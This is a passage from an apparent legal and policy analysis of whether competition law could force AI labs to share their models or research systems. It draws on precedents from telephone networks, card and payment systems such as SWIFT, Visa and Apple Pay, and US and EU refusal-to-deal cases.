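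The number of lines leased with switching had already begun to fall, reaching 16.5 million by December 2004, by the FCC's count. The entrants' overall share held up better, at 19.1% of lines in June 2005, according to Converge Digest's *Mobile Surpasses Fixed Lines in US*, and about 18%, or 28.7 million lines, at the end of 2007, according to FCC figures carried by HispanicAd. But the two most famous entrants, AT&T and MCI, were no longer independent. SBC, one of the regional companies created by the break-up, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon, descended from another, bought MCI.

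### How technology got around the local line

More importantly, people began to need the local line less. Between June 2004 and December 2007, the established companies' lines fell from 148.1 million to 129.7 million, while mobile subscriptions rose from 167.3 million to 249.2 million. Cable companies, which already had a wire into many homes, went from 1.1 million telephone customers in December 2000 to 3.3 million in June 2004, according to an FCC presentation. Internet calling later made it cheaper for them to add more.

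New technology had undone part of the monopoly once before. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Greene recalled that people had taken AT&T's monopoly for granted until microwaves could replace copper wire over long distances. In 1982, he had refused to stop AT&T from developing ways around the local lines it was giving up. He thought such technology would eventually lower prices but that large-scale use was still some time away, which turned out to be about twenty years.

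That is a long time for customers to pay monopoly prices, so the access rules may still have been useful even though the local network was eventually bypassed. The bypass was also only partial. A mobile call to a home telephone still needed the local network, many households kept both mobile and landline service, and the regional Bell companies owned much of the mobile industry. Cable carried 2% of wired lines in mid-2004.

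If someone asks a court to make a lab share its AI research system, the lab will probably argue that a cheaper method will soon make the system unnecessary. This argument is stronger for software than it was for copper wire, but it will be weaker if the lab's own system is the most likely source of the cheaper method.

### From data processing to net neutrality

Alongside the fight over leasing, the FCC developed a milder duty. From the late 1960s, companies began to sell data processing over telephone lines, and AT&T could have favoured its own data services. In a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries, the FCC separated basic transmission from the "enhanced" services that ran over it. Its 1980 decision required AT&T to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, which bought transmission on the same terms as outside firms. In 1986 the FCC began to replace the subsidiary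 requirement with rules on equal connection and accounting.

Under these neutrality rules, the owner keeps its network but must treat similar customers alike, including its own business. The rules helped early internet providers, which reached their customers over ordinary telephone lines.

The law has been much less stable for broadband. In 2002 the FCC classified cable internet access as an "information service", which put it outside the common carrier rules, and in 2005 it did the same for broadband over telephone lines. It then spent years trying to bring back part of those rules as net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favour particular websites and services. An appeals court struck down the main net neutrality rules in 2014 because the FCC was treating providers as common carriers after classifying them as something else. The FCC reclassified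 them as common carriers in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024.

On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order. It held that broadband providers offer an information service under the statute, so the FCC could not impose common carrier duties on them. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute, even when that reading changed. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. California and some other states kept their own neutrality laws. In both this case and the railway switching case decided in 2025, judges thought the agency had gone further than its statute allowed. An agency that tried to regulate access to AI under an old communications law would risk losing in court for the same reason.

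In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) avoid this problem by proposing new legislation. It would bar companies that sell access to AI models from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality between similar users, and their own uses would count in the comparison. They could still turn away criminals or slow spammers. Like a common carrier duty, this would help a start-up that builds on another company's model far more than a rival that wants an unreleased research system.

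## How did competition law open payment systems to outsiders?

MCI needed access to one company's wires, whereas a new bank or card issuer needs connections to thousands of other firms, which often decide together whether to admit it.

Most payments involve two banks, the payer's and the recipient's. Around 2000, when someone in the US bought $100 of goods with a Visa or MasterCard card, the shop typically received $98. The bank that had issued the card kept $1.40, and the bank that handled the shop's card payments kept 60 cents. These figures come from *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2003), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against both card companies. Visa and MasterCard passed messages between the two banks. An issuer outside their networks could print its own cards, but it would have needed to attract shops and cardholders together, because few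 of either would join without the other.

The owners of the existing networks also had a reason to keep newcomers out, because they competed for customers with anyone who applied to join. About 14,000 banks owned Visa's American arm and about 20,000 owned MasterCard, with many belonging to both. The problem was much the same for ordinary bank transfers. The Swedish Competition Authority (2006) warned in *Sweden* that no bank could compete without using the payment infrastructure, and that Sweden had no rules requiring non-discriminatory terms.

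### SWIFT and the French post office

SWIFT, a cooperative that banks founded in Belgium in 1973, runs the main network for international payment instructions. It carries only the messages, and banks settle the payments elsewhere. Its member banks own it and elect its board, so they decided who else could use it. In *Origins and Development of SWIFT*, Susan Scott and Markos Zachariadis recount that the members voted in 1987 to admit securities dealers, exchanges and clearing institutions. The members voted against admitting international fund managers, who got in only in 1992. By then, Scott and Zachariadis suggest, financial firms around the world had little choice but to join.

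La Poste, the French post office, ran accounts for the public and wanted to use SWIFT. SWIFT refused because La Poste did not meet its membership criteria, so La Poste complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission's preliminary view was that SWIFT's network was an essential facility and that SWIFT had abused its dominance by setting unjustified criteria and applying them in a discriminatory way.

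SWIFT settled in 1997 by agreeing to admit any institution that met the standards for access to national payment systems set by the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank. Those standards generally reserved direct access for supervised banks, but allowed exceptions for other institutions that held customer accounts and either had a recognised supervisor or were unlikely to fail because of their public status. The Commission took no formal decision against SWIFT, so no court ruled on whether the network was an essential facility. La Poste's bank later offered its corporate clients services over the network, according to Post & Parcel's *La Poste Bank launches SwifNet*.

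The undertaking replaced an admission test written by the applicant's competitors with one written by central bankers, who would not lose business if La Poste joined. It did not give everyone a right to join.

### Why Visa could keep Discover out

The retailer Sears launched the Discover card in 1985 and soon wanted to issue Visa cards as well. When a Sears bank applied to Visa in 1988, Visa's board adopted a bylaw excluding any applicant that issued Discover, American Express or other cards the board considered competitive. According to the Tenth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc.* (1994), Sears then tried to get around the bylaw in 1990 by buying the assets of a bankrupt savings and loan in Sandy, Utah, including its Visa membership. It ordered 1.5 million Visa cards for a new low-cost programme, but Visa found out by accident, cancelled the printing and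 applied the bylaw.

Sears sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a jury found in its favour. The trial judge let the verdict stand, although he said he would have decided the other way. The Tenth Circuit reversed.

Both sides had agreed that competition took place among card issuers, and no issuer was very large. Sears had about 5% of the market. The court put Citicorp, the biggest, at 21.9%, apparently because it divided by Visa and MasterCard's combined 72% share when it should have multiplied. The trial court's figure of 11.4% looks right and further weakens the case for market power. Sears also offered no evidence that it needed Visa. It had already issued 24 million Discover cards, more than Citicorp's 21 million, and it could have sold a low-cost card on its own network. The court accepted Visa's argument that Sears wanted a free ride on a brand and operating systems it had chosen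 to compete against.

Visa compared itself to researchers who put their talent and money into a small laboratory and then have to let rivals in. Sears called the comparison naive. It argued that Visa was a network open to almost everyone except Sears, and that such a network becomes more efficient as it gains members.

That argument works against a company seeking access to automated AI research. A bank that joins a card network brings cardholders to the shops and perhaps shops to the cardholders, which partly makes up for the business it takes from other members. A lab that shares its unreleased research system gets little such benefit, and its lead over the recipient becomes smaller and less valuable. The analogy works better for a model that a lab already sells, because more users bring revenue and often better tools built around the model. But Sears lost even though the network argument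 supported its case.

The opinion also quotes a 1988 U.S. Department of Justice policy on joint ventures. The department thought that forcing research ventures to license their results to everyone would discourage firms from forming them, and that some firms might skip risky projects and sue for access to others' results instead. It would generally object to exclusion only if the excluded firm could not compete in a market where the venture's members were exercising market power, and the exclusion was not reasonably related to running the venture efficiently. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sears's case in 1995.

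### The same card in Europe

Discover's owner, by 1999 the investment bank Morgan Stanley, did better in Europe. Its British subsidiary issued MasterCard cards. Morgan Stanley also wanted to handle card payments for British shops, and said that no one could enter that business without belonging to both Visa and MasterCard. Visa refused to admit it because it owned a competing network, even though Discover did not operate in Europe.

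Morgan Stanley complained in April 2000 that Visa refused to let it join, and Visa admitted it as a member in September 2006. The European Commission's *Morgan Stanley / Visa International and Visa Europe* (2007) found that the refusal had been illegal, and the Commission fined Visa €10.2 million. Like the Tenth Circuit case, this one was about an agreement among competitors, so the Commission did not have to prove that any one firm was dominant.

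Visa again raised concerns about free-riding. The Commission separately examined Visa's operating rules, its chip-and-PIN and fraud prevention technology, and its commercial strategies still under development, and held that none of them justified keeping Morgan Stanley out. It also noted that Visa had eventually admitted Morgan Stanley without citing any change in the circumstances that had concerned it for six and a half years. EUbusiness reports that the Commission called the refusal "unjustified and discriminatory" and thought Morgan Stanley had the plans and expertise to improve a highly concentrated market.

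The two cases are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. Sears was already a large card issuer in the United States, so exclusion from Visa denied it one more way of reaching customers. In Britain, the Commission found that exclusion from Visa kept Morgan Stanley out of the business of serving shops altogether. A well-funded AI lab with its own frontier models looks more like Sears than Morgan Stanley.

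### When members may not deal with a rival

American Express wanted banks to issue its cards; it did not want to join Visa. A Visa bylaw of 1991 and a MasterCard policy of 1996 stopped the networks' members from issuing American Express cards. A bank could issue both Visa and MasterCard, but it would lose both if it added American Express or Discover. The US Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States* (2002) that the networks adopted these rules to thwart competition from American Express and Discover.

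The Second Circuit agreed that the rules were illegal. It looked at competition between networks, whereas the Tenth Circuit had looked at competition between issuers. In 1999 Visa's members handled about 47% of the value of card transactions and MasterCard's about 26%, against 20% for American Express and 6% for Discover. Merchants testified that they could not stop accepting Visa or MasterCard even if the price rose sharply. These shares are close to those in the Sears case, so the choice of market explains much of the difference between the two rulings.

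The evidence of harm was unusually good because the rules did not apply everywhere. Banco Popular issued American Express cards in Puerto Rico, where the rules did not stop it. It and two other banks would have issued them on the mainland if the rules had allowed it. In other countries, Visa had improved its offers to banks because American Express was competing for their business. The networks argued that they needed loyalty to hold together, but their members had been issuing each other's cards for years without any sign of collapse.

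Visa and MasterCard also compared themselves to Coca-Cola signing an exclusive contract with its truckers. The court rejected this because Visa and MasterCard were "consortiums of competitors", and the 20,000 or so banks that ran them had agreed not to compete with one another in a certain way. A single AI lab that made its cloud supplier promise not to serve a rival would be much closer to Coca-Cola, which would make it harder to challenge on this precedent. If several leading labs made the same demand together, they would be in Visa's position.

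The rules ended, and in 2008 Visa and MasterCard agreed to pay Discover $2.75 billion to settle its claim for damages. Nobody had to design terms of access or set a price. It is simpler for a court to strike down a rule that keeps third parties from dealing with a competitor than to make the network's owner deal with that competitor directly.

The Justice Department sued Visa again in September 2024, this time over debit cards and under section 2 as well as section 1. It says that more than 60% of US debit transactions run on Visa's network and that Visa collects over $7 billion a year in fees on them. It alleges that Visa penalises merchants and banks that send too many payments over cheaper networks, and pays technology companies that might otherwise build their own. In June 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case. The judge decided only that the alleged conduct would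 break the law if it occurred, and the department still had to prove that it did.

### The chip in the iPhone

The European case most similar to that of a single AI lab concerned Apple. People pay with an iPhone at a shop's terminal through a short-range radio chip, known as NFC. Until 2024, only Apple's service, Apple Pay, could use the chip for payments in shops. Banks could put their cards into Apple Pay but could not offer a competing wallet. In May 2022, the European Commission charged Apple with abusing its dominance by refusing rivals access to the chip.

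Apple settled in July 2024 with commitments that bind it for ten years across the European Economic Area. It agreed to give competing wallets free access to the chip under fair and objective eligibility criteria, to let them use Face ID, and to let users choose one of them as the default. An independent trustee monitors compliance. The Commission did not formally find that Apple had broken the law.

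Apple's commitments let rival wallets make payments without access to the secure element, the protected part of the phone where Apple Pay keeps card details. Rivals instead use host card emulation, in which the wallet app handles the card details in software. A lab might similarly let outsiders run research on its servers without handing over the model.

Apple first proposed to admit only developers that were licensed payment firms or had a contract with one. It dropped that condition for access to the chip after competitors and others commented on the draft. Vipps, a Norwegian payment company, launched the first competing wallet in December 2024. The access order therefore produced an entrant within five months, but about two and a half years after the charges.

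### Access by statute

The EU had meanwhile written a more general right of access into law. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, covers two kinds.

The first is access to customers' accounts. Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to read her transactions, or wants to pay a shop straight from her account without a card. Once she consents and her bank has checked her identity, the bank must let the app's provider see the account or start the payment. The provider needs no contract with the bank, so the bank has little chance to delay or to charge for the basic service. The provider must be authorised by or registered with a national regulator, and must have insurance or a similar guarantee. A bank can block the provider if it has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the incident to the regulator.

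The second is access to the payment systems themselves. Under PSD2, admission rules must be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and may restrict access only as far as necessary to guard against specific risks, such as a member's failure to pay. However, the directive exempted the systems that matter most to financial stability, so many licensed payment firms still had to go through a bank they competed with. In 2024, the EU began to remove that obstacle with a law on instant payments.

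PSD2 gave providers a right of access to accounts, but they complained for years about badly working connections, and further legislation was needed to deal with them. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on PSD2's successor, a third directive and a directly applicable regulation. The new rules specify more precisely which obstacles banks may not put in a provider's way, and give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing permissions. They also require phone makers to give payment apps the access they need on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

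The United States has had more trouble. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their own financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finish the rule implementing it until October 2024. The rule required banks to share the data, free of charge, with apps that a customer had authorised. A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued at once. Under new leadership, the bureau first asked the court to throw out the rule, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. By November, JPMorgan Chase had signed contracts requiring the main data intermediaries to pay for access.

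### Who is safe to admit

A bank in a payment system can endanger the other members far more than a toll-paying railroad endangered the others on the St. Louis bridge. If the bank is due to pay them €50 million at the end of the day and fails at noon, they may not get their money, and some may then be unable to pay their own debts. Payment law therefore had to open networks to outsiders while still allowing some applicants to be turned away.

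The European Commission's *Notice on the application of the EC competition rules to cross-border credit transfers* (1995) set out the principle, two years before SWIFT's undertaking, that a payment system that is an essential facility should admit anyone who meets its criteria. The criteria can cover financial standing, technical capacity and creditworthiness. The system has to put them in writing, be able to justify them objectively, and give rejected applicants its reasons.

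Supervision continues after admission. According to the ECB, the G10 central banks jointly oversee SWIFT's security and reliability, with Belgium's in the lead. The Banque de France explains that SWIFT can suspend a user for IT security reasons, for breach of contract or to comply with the law, but cannot impose political sanctions of its own. It says SWIFT excluded Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it.

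Wider access can make a payment system safer or more dangerous. The BIS, which central banks own, lists new operational and financial risks from letting more firms connect directly, but notes that these firms no longer depend on a few large banks. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, warns that providers with direct access can use it to discriminate against the competitors they serve, and notes that many banks have cut off money-transfer firms, citing risk. An outsider can rarely tell whether such a bank is being careful or getting rid of a competitor, which is a good reason to have a regulator check the refusal.

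The opening of payment systems is the closest precedent for compelled access to a dangerous technology. For AI, a regulator could license access seekers before they approached a lab, and the lab could refuse a licensed one only for reasons it was willing to defend to the regulator. But payment regulators have decades of experience with failing banks, and they can express much of the risk in money and cover it with capital, collateral or insurance. There is no agreed way to do this for AI research, where the worst outcome might be a weapon or a system that nobody can control, so vetting access seekers would be considerably harder. Suspending access would also be a weaker safeguard, at least against a customer that already had its own copy of the model.

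## When will a US court order a monopolist to deal with a rival?

A lab that builds a research system alone and keeps it to itself has made no agreement with competitors, unlike the St. Louis railroads or the banks behind Visa. A rival that wanted access would have to rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. The rival would have to show that the lab has monopoly power and won or kept it through anticompetitive conduct, rather than a better product, business skill or luck. US courts rarely treat a refusal to help a competitor as anticompetitive, and they have become more reluctant to do so since 2004.

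### The right to choose customers

Colgate, the soap maker, told shops what to charge for its products and stopped supplying those that charged less. The government prosecuted it for fixing prices with its dealers. In 1919 the Supreme Court sided with Colgate, holding that a private manufacturer could choose its customers and announce in advance whom it would refuse to supply. But the Court limited this right to companies without "any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

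Courts now start from the same rule even when the defendant is a monopolist. In *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the Supreme Court encouraged this in *Trinko* (2004) by misleadingly leaving out the words about monopoly when it quoted the rule.

### Three defendants that had to deal

The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news. An applicant that competed with a member had to pay a large fee and win a majority vote, unless that member waived its objection. Members could not pass news to outsiders. In 1945 the Supreme Court held these bylaws illegal, even though excluded newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still choose its members, but it could no longer count competition with existing members against an applicant. As Maurer and Scotchmer note, the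 courts decided the case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, so it is weak support for a claim against a company acting alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is a closer match. Otter Tail, an electricity company, sold power to households and businesses in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts with some towns expired, they wanted to run their own local systems, so they needed to buy wholesale power and bring it in over Otter Tail's lines. Otter Tail refused to sell them power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. Four of the seven Justices who took part upheld an order requiring it to do both. They found that Otter Tail had used its control of the lines to stop towns from replacing it. The antitrust order required Otter Tail to carry the electricity, which federal regulators had no power to require.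 However, Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, so the order mostly extended an existing service to the towns.

The leading case involved four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of them, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket and divided the proceeds. The larger company then demanded a bigger share and ended the arrangement when Highlands refused. Highlands tried to recreate the joint ticket by buying lift tickets from the larger company, which refused to sell them even at full retail price. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, adds that the larger company rejected vouchers it could have exchanged for their full cash value. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

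A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1985. The larger company had given up sales and disadvantaged its own customers without a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was accepting a loss to weaken Highlands. The appeals court had called the joint ticket an essential facility, but the Supreme Court found it unnecessary to consider that theory.

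### Trinko's three arguments

*Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) arose from the 1996 law that made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon under section 2, complaining that Verizon was filling AT&T's orders late or badly to drive customers away from AT&T. All nine Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, three of them only because the plaintiff lacked standing to sue, according to a client bulletin of the same title by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2004).

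Justice Scalia's opinion for the other six gave three reasons why courts should seldom make a company deal with its competitors. The first, which also applies to the jetty, was that forced sharing gives both the owner and its competitors less reason to invest.

Scalia also thought courts were bad at managing forced sharing, which requires a judge to set the price, quantity and other terms and keep them up to date. Even specialist regulators had found it hard to price telephone lines.

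His last argument was that competitors forced to negotiate with each other may collude, by fixing prices or dividing customers. This risk seems real for AI labs. A lab that rented its research agents to a rival could learn which problems the rival was working on, and the two might then avoid each other's projects.

*Aspen* did not help the law firm. Verizon had never leased these network parts voluntarily, so its reluctance did not show whether it was giving up profit to hurt AT&T. Verizon also did not sell them to the public. They existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to develop new systems to offer them. Scalia placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2.

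The Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or repudiate it. It added that the doctrine, even if it existed, would serve no purpose where a regulator could already order access. Lower courts can therefore still use the doctrine, but no Supreme Court decision endorses it.

Hovenkamp would have preferred a narrower ruling. The 1996 law gave the law firm no right to sue over Verizon's failures, and the Court could have held only that antitrust law did not provide one either. Instead, it discussed duties to deal in general, and lower courts have applied that discussion to industries with no regulator.

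### Access at a hopeless price

In *linkLine* (2009), independent internet providers bought wholesale connections from AT&T and competed with its own internet service. They claimed that AT&T was squeezing them with a high wholesale price and a low retail price. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply them, and therefore none to supply them at a price that let them make money. Its retail price was illegal only if it was predatory, meaning below cost and with a good prospect of recovering the losses later. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) stresses the Court's refusal to "alchemize" two failed claims into a new kind of liability.

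The ruling matters a lot to start-ups that build on another company's model. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant and pays a lab $100 a month for a typical customer's use of its model. The lab then launches its own assistant at $90 a month. If the start-up matches that price, it loses money on a typical customer, but under *linkLine* it has no case unless the lab already had a duty to supply it or the $90 price is predatory. Lawyers may reasonably call such terms a refusal to deal, but that doesn't help the start-up, because most refusals to deal are lawful in the US.

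### The profit-sacrifice test

*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) shows how narrow the *Aspen* exception has become. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft gave outside software companies access to features that let their programs work more closely with the Windows file browser. It later withdrew that access. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said the withdrawal delayed its products and protected Microsoft's monopoly in operating systems.

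The Tenth Circuit ruled for Microsoft in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court Justice. Novell could show that the two companies had dealt with each other before, but it also had to show that Microsoft had given up short-term profit and that doing so made sense only because it harmed competition. The court counted profits across all of Microsoft, including those from its own office software, and found no evidence of a sacrifice. *Clarifying Antitrust Law by Straightening Teeth* (Truth on the Market, 2024) reports that the Sixth and Eighth Circuits have also used versions of this test, which economists call the "no economic sense" test.

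*FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) made such orders harder to obtain. Qualcomm owned patents that every maker of mobile phone chips needed, but it licensed them to phone makers and refused to license competing chip makers. A trial judge ordered it to license its competitors, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Qualcomm earned more by licensing phone makers, so its policy sacrificed no short-term profit. The court also treated a refusal as grounds for liability only where its "only conceivable" purpose was to exclude competition.

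In most circuits, a plaintiff must show that the monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and that it lost money by doing so that it could expect to recover only by excluding a rival. Some courts also require that the monopolist still sells the product to similar customers. Slawson finds all these conditions in a 2021 ruling that dismissed the government's refusal-to-deal claim against Facebook. The court added that Facebook could lawfully refuse to deal with any competitor it had never dealt with.

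To apply the test, suppose a lab earns $40 million a year from selling model access to a competitor and spends $25 million on serving it. Cutting the competitor off costs the lab $15 million a year. If the freed chips sit idle, the lab has clearly sacrificed profit. If another customer takes the capacity at the same price, the lab has sacrificed nothing. If the competitor's customers immediately switch to the lab and bring in $20 million of profit, the lab is $5 million better off in the first year. Under *Novell*, the refusal in this third case would probably be lawful, even though it harms the competitor most.

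### What the courts did in 2026

The Ninth Circuit issued two important rulings on refusals to deal in 2026, one for a defendant and one against.

In the Ninth Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), a medical technology company had built a feature that used heart rate readings from the Apple Watch to detect an irregular heartbeat. In 2018 Apple changed the algorithm behind those readings and stopped sharing data from the old one, so AliveCor's feature no longer worked reliably. Apple released its own heart monitoring feature around the same time. AliveCor had internal documents in which Apple recognised that changing the algorithm could harm competitors' features.

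AliveCor still lost. It did not argue that *Aspen* applied, so it needed the essential facilities doctrine, which the Ninth Circuit treats as a separate exception. Network Law Review notes that other courts recognise only one exception. The Ninth Circuit used roughly the four elements from MCI's case against AT&T, and AliveCor failed on the first, which requires the facility to be essential. Apple's own feature didn't use the old data, so the data could not be essential for competing with that feature. Apple also gave outside developers the data that its feature did use. AliveCor replied that this data supported only an inferior product. The judges held that the doctrine protects a competitor's ability to compete, but does not entitle it to whatever would improve its product.

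In October, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling for Align, which makes Invisalign clear plastic aligners. Dentists order Invisalign using a digital scan of the patient's mouth, and Align also makes scanners. It ended an agreement that had let dentists order Invisalign with scanners made by a competitor, 3Shape. The AAI, an antitrust advocacy group, says the trial judge accepted that this had substantially harmed competition but ruled for Align because of its business justification. Law360's *9th Circ. Revives Antitrust Suits Against Invisalign* reports that Align's true reason for ending the agreement is still in dispute.

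Under the ruling, as Hovenkamp describes it, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant had no reasonable and genuine business reason. It usually cannot win by showing that the harm to competition outweighed a genuine reason. The decision still makes *Aspen* easier to use, because a defendant that offers a respectable explanation may have to persuade a jury that this was its real reason. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2024) had urged the court to require a reason that was both "valid" and "sufficient".

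The judges were also interested in the distinction between primary and secondary refusals. In a primary refusal, a competitor wants to copy or share the technology in which the defendant is dominant. In a secondary refusal, it only wants to connect its own product to that technology, as 3Shape wanted its scanners to work with Invisalign aligners. Hovenkamp considers this distinction extremely important because secondary refusals resemble tying, where a company makes customers take two products together, and courts are more willing to condemn tying.

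Other circuits have also allowed such claims. Jonathan Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, cites *Viamedia* (2020), in which the Seventh Circuit rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended duties to deal. Kanter is not a neutral source, since he led the Justice Department's antitrust division when it filed the Align brief, but he is right about the opinion.

Plaintiffs also try to avoid the strict test by describing the conduct as something else. CoStar (2026), a property data company, told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit had let its competitor CREXi do this in antitrust counterclaims against CoStar. CREXi denied it. The same appeals court refused to let AliveCor relabel its claim, so relabeling alone is unlikely to help an AI company that is really asking for access.

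### A lab that ends a rival's paid access

Suppose a lab has sold model access for two years to a competing developer of coding agents, which pays the list price and has never missed a payment. The lab then closes the developer's account but continues to serve hundreds of similar customers. If the lab has monopoly power, the developer has about as strong a refusal-to-deal case as US law allows. The arrangement was voluntary and profitable, the service has a market price, and a court could order the lab to restore a service it still sells.

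The lab would probably argue that it needed the chips itself. Slawson thinks a cloud company may lawfully stop supplying AI competitors and use the computing power itself if this greatly improves its own model. If the model barely improves, the explanation may be a pretext, but a court that accepts any conceivable reason would still rule for the company. This defence would be strong because leading labs have little idle capacity. To rebut it, the developer would need internal messages or records of how the lab had used the freed chips.

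The lab might also say that the developer broke its terms of use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, but had until then enforced such terms only by suspending accounts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. But a lab can stop supplying a customer without winning a contract case, and a real worry that a competitor was copying its model would be a respectable reason to do so. The defence would look much weaker if the lab had known about the competitor's product for two years and objected only after launching its own.

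The developer's position also depends on how it uses the access. A developer that puts the model inside its own coding tool resembles 3Shape with its scanners. A developer that uses the model's answers to train a replacement wants to share the lab's primary technology, so *Trinko*'s argument about investment fully applies.

### A lab that never sells its research system

Now suppose the lab uses a much stronger system internally and has never offered it to anyone. A rival offers a generous price to rent it and gets no reply.

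This rival would probably fail the *Aspen* test at the start because it can point to no earlier arrangement, other customers or market price. The lab has an obvious lawful reason to turn down the money, even though doing so may look like a sacrifice. It wants to keep its best tool and use it to release better products. It may also need all the computing power that the system can use. The system is internal to the lab, as Verizon's network parts were to Verizon, but no statute has required the lab to make it available to others.

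Older cases about unreleased products are just as discouraging. In 1972 Kodak launched a new camera together with a new film format. Berkey Photo, which sold competing cameras, argued that Kodak should have told it about the format in advance. The Second Circuit held in 1979 that even a monopolist has no general duty to disclose its new products early. In 1999 another appeals court cancelled an order requiring Intel to keep giving Intergraph, a workstation maker, advance information about its chips. Intel had supplied that information before, so Intergraph had a stronger case than a rival lab that had never had access.

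The rival's remaining claim is under the essential facilities doctrine, probably in the Ninth Circuit, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The rival would have a stronger case than AliveCor in one respect, because Apple gave others the same data that its own feature used, while this lab reserves for itself a system better than anything it sells. But a rival that runs its own research agents would have trouble proving that it needed access, as MCI did with long-distance lines. Making progress six months slower is a serious commercial problem, but it seems much like AliveCor's complaint about having to offer an inferior product.

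The rival's chances would improve somewhat if the lab began renting the system to selected drug companies or universities. The rival could then compare itself to the towns in *Otter Tail*, which wanted a service that the power company already provided to others. The lab could still answer that a drug company is not a similar customer because it poses no threat to the lab. A court that required an earlier arrangement between the lab and this particular rival would not consider whether the customers were similar.

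### The FTC and the states

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has said that this covers more than the Sherman Act does, and the commission interpreted it broadly in a November 2022 policy statement. Only the commission can enforce section 5. It can order a company to change its conduct, but it can't award a competitor triple damages.

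The commission has already tried to use section 5 against a refusal of access. The dominant publisher of American flight schedules refused to list small commuter airlines' connecting flights alongside those of the large airlines. The commission ordered it to stop discriminating, but in 1980 the Second Circuit overturned the order, relying on *Colgate*. The publisher didn't run an airline and gained no monopoly by the refusal, so the commission would have a better argument against a lab that competes with the company it turns away. But judges have mostly rejected a duty to deal under the Sherman Act, and the commission's loss against Qualcomm suggests they would be sceptical.

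State law can prohibit some conduct that federal antitrust law permits. Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans "unfair" business practices. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected the game maker Epic's federal claims against Apple but upheld an order under section 17200 that required Apple to let app developers tell customers about other ways to pay. AliveCor also brought a section 17200 claim, but lost it in the trial court and did not appeal that ruling.

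The order in *Epic v. Apple* removed a restriction Apple had imposed on developers already using its platform. A state court could perhaps remove a lab's ban on building competing models in the same way. Ordering the lab to hand over an unreleased research system would be a much larger step.

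## When must a dominant firm share under EU law?

A company that would lose in an American court may still win access to a rival's technology in Europe. EU competition law covers what foreign firms do on European markets, so it applies to American AI labs with customers there. EU judges apply a strict test to some refusals to share and a much looser one to others, depending largely on whether the lab built the system for itself or for others to use.

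Article 102 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. EU courts hold that dominance, though lawful, brings a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. According to Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), an authority or court first decides whether the firm is dominant, then whether its conduct distorts effective competition, and the firm can then try to justify the conduct as necessary or efficient. For most kinds of conduct, the authority has to show that the firm departed from normal competition in a way capable of excluding rivals. It doesn't have to show that the firm gave up profit, which many American plaintiffs fail to prove.

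### Television guides and newspaper rounds

In a 1992 decision about a ferry port, the European Commission defined an "essential facility" as one "without access to which competitors cannot provide services to their customers" (quoted in *The “Essential Facilities” Doctrine in EC Competition Law*, 1999). The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, developed its own conditions case by case.

The first important case was *Magill* (1995). Three broadcasters with channels available in Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes only. A publisher called Magill put all the listings into one magazine, and the broadcasters used their copyright to stop it. The Commission ordered them to license the listings. The broadcasters denied that it had the power to do so, but the Court of Justice held that a compulsory licence was necessary in this case, according to the European Audiovisual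 Observatory. The Court stressed that the circumstances were exceptional. The refusal had kept a new product with potential demand off the market, the broadcasters had no objective reason to refuse, and nobody else could sell a weekly guide.

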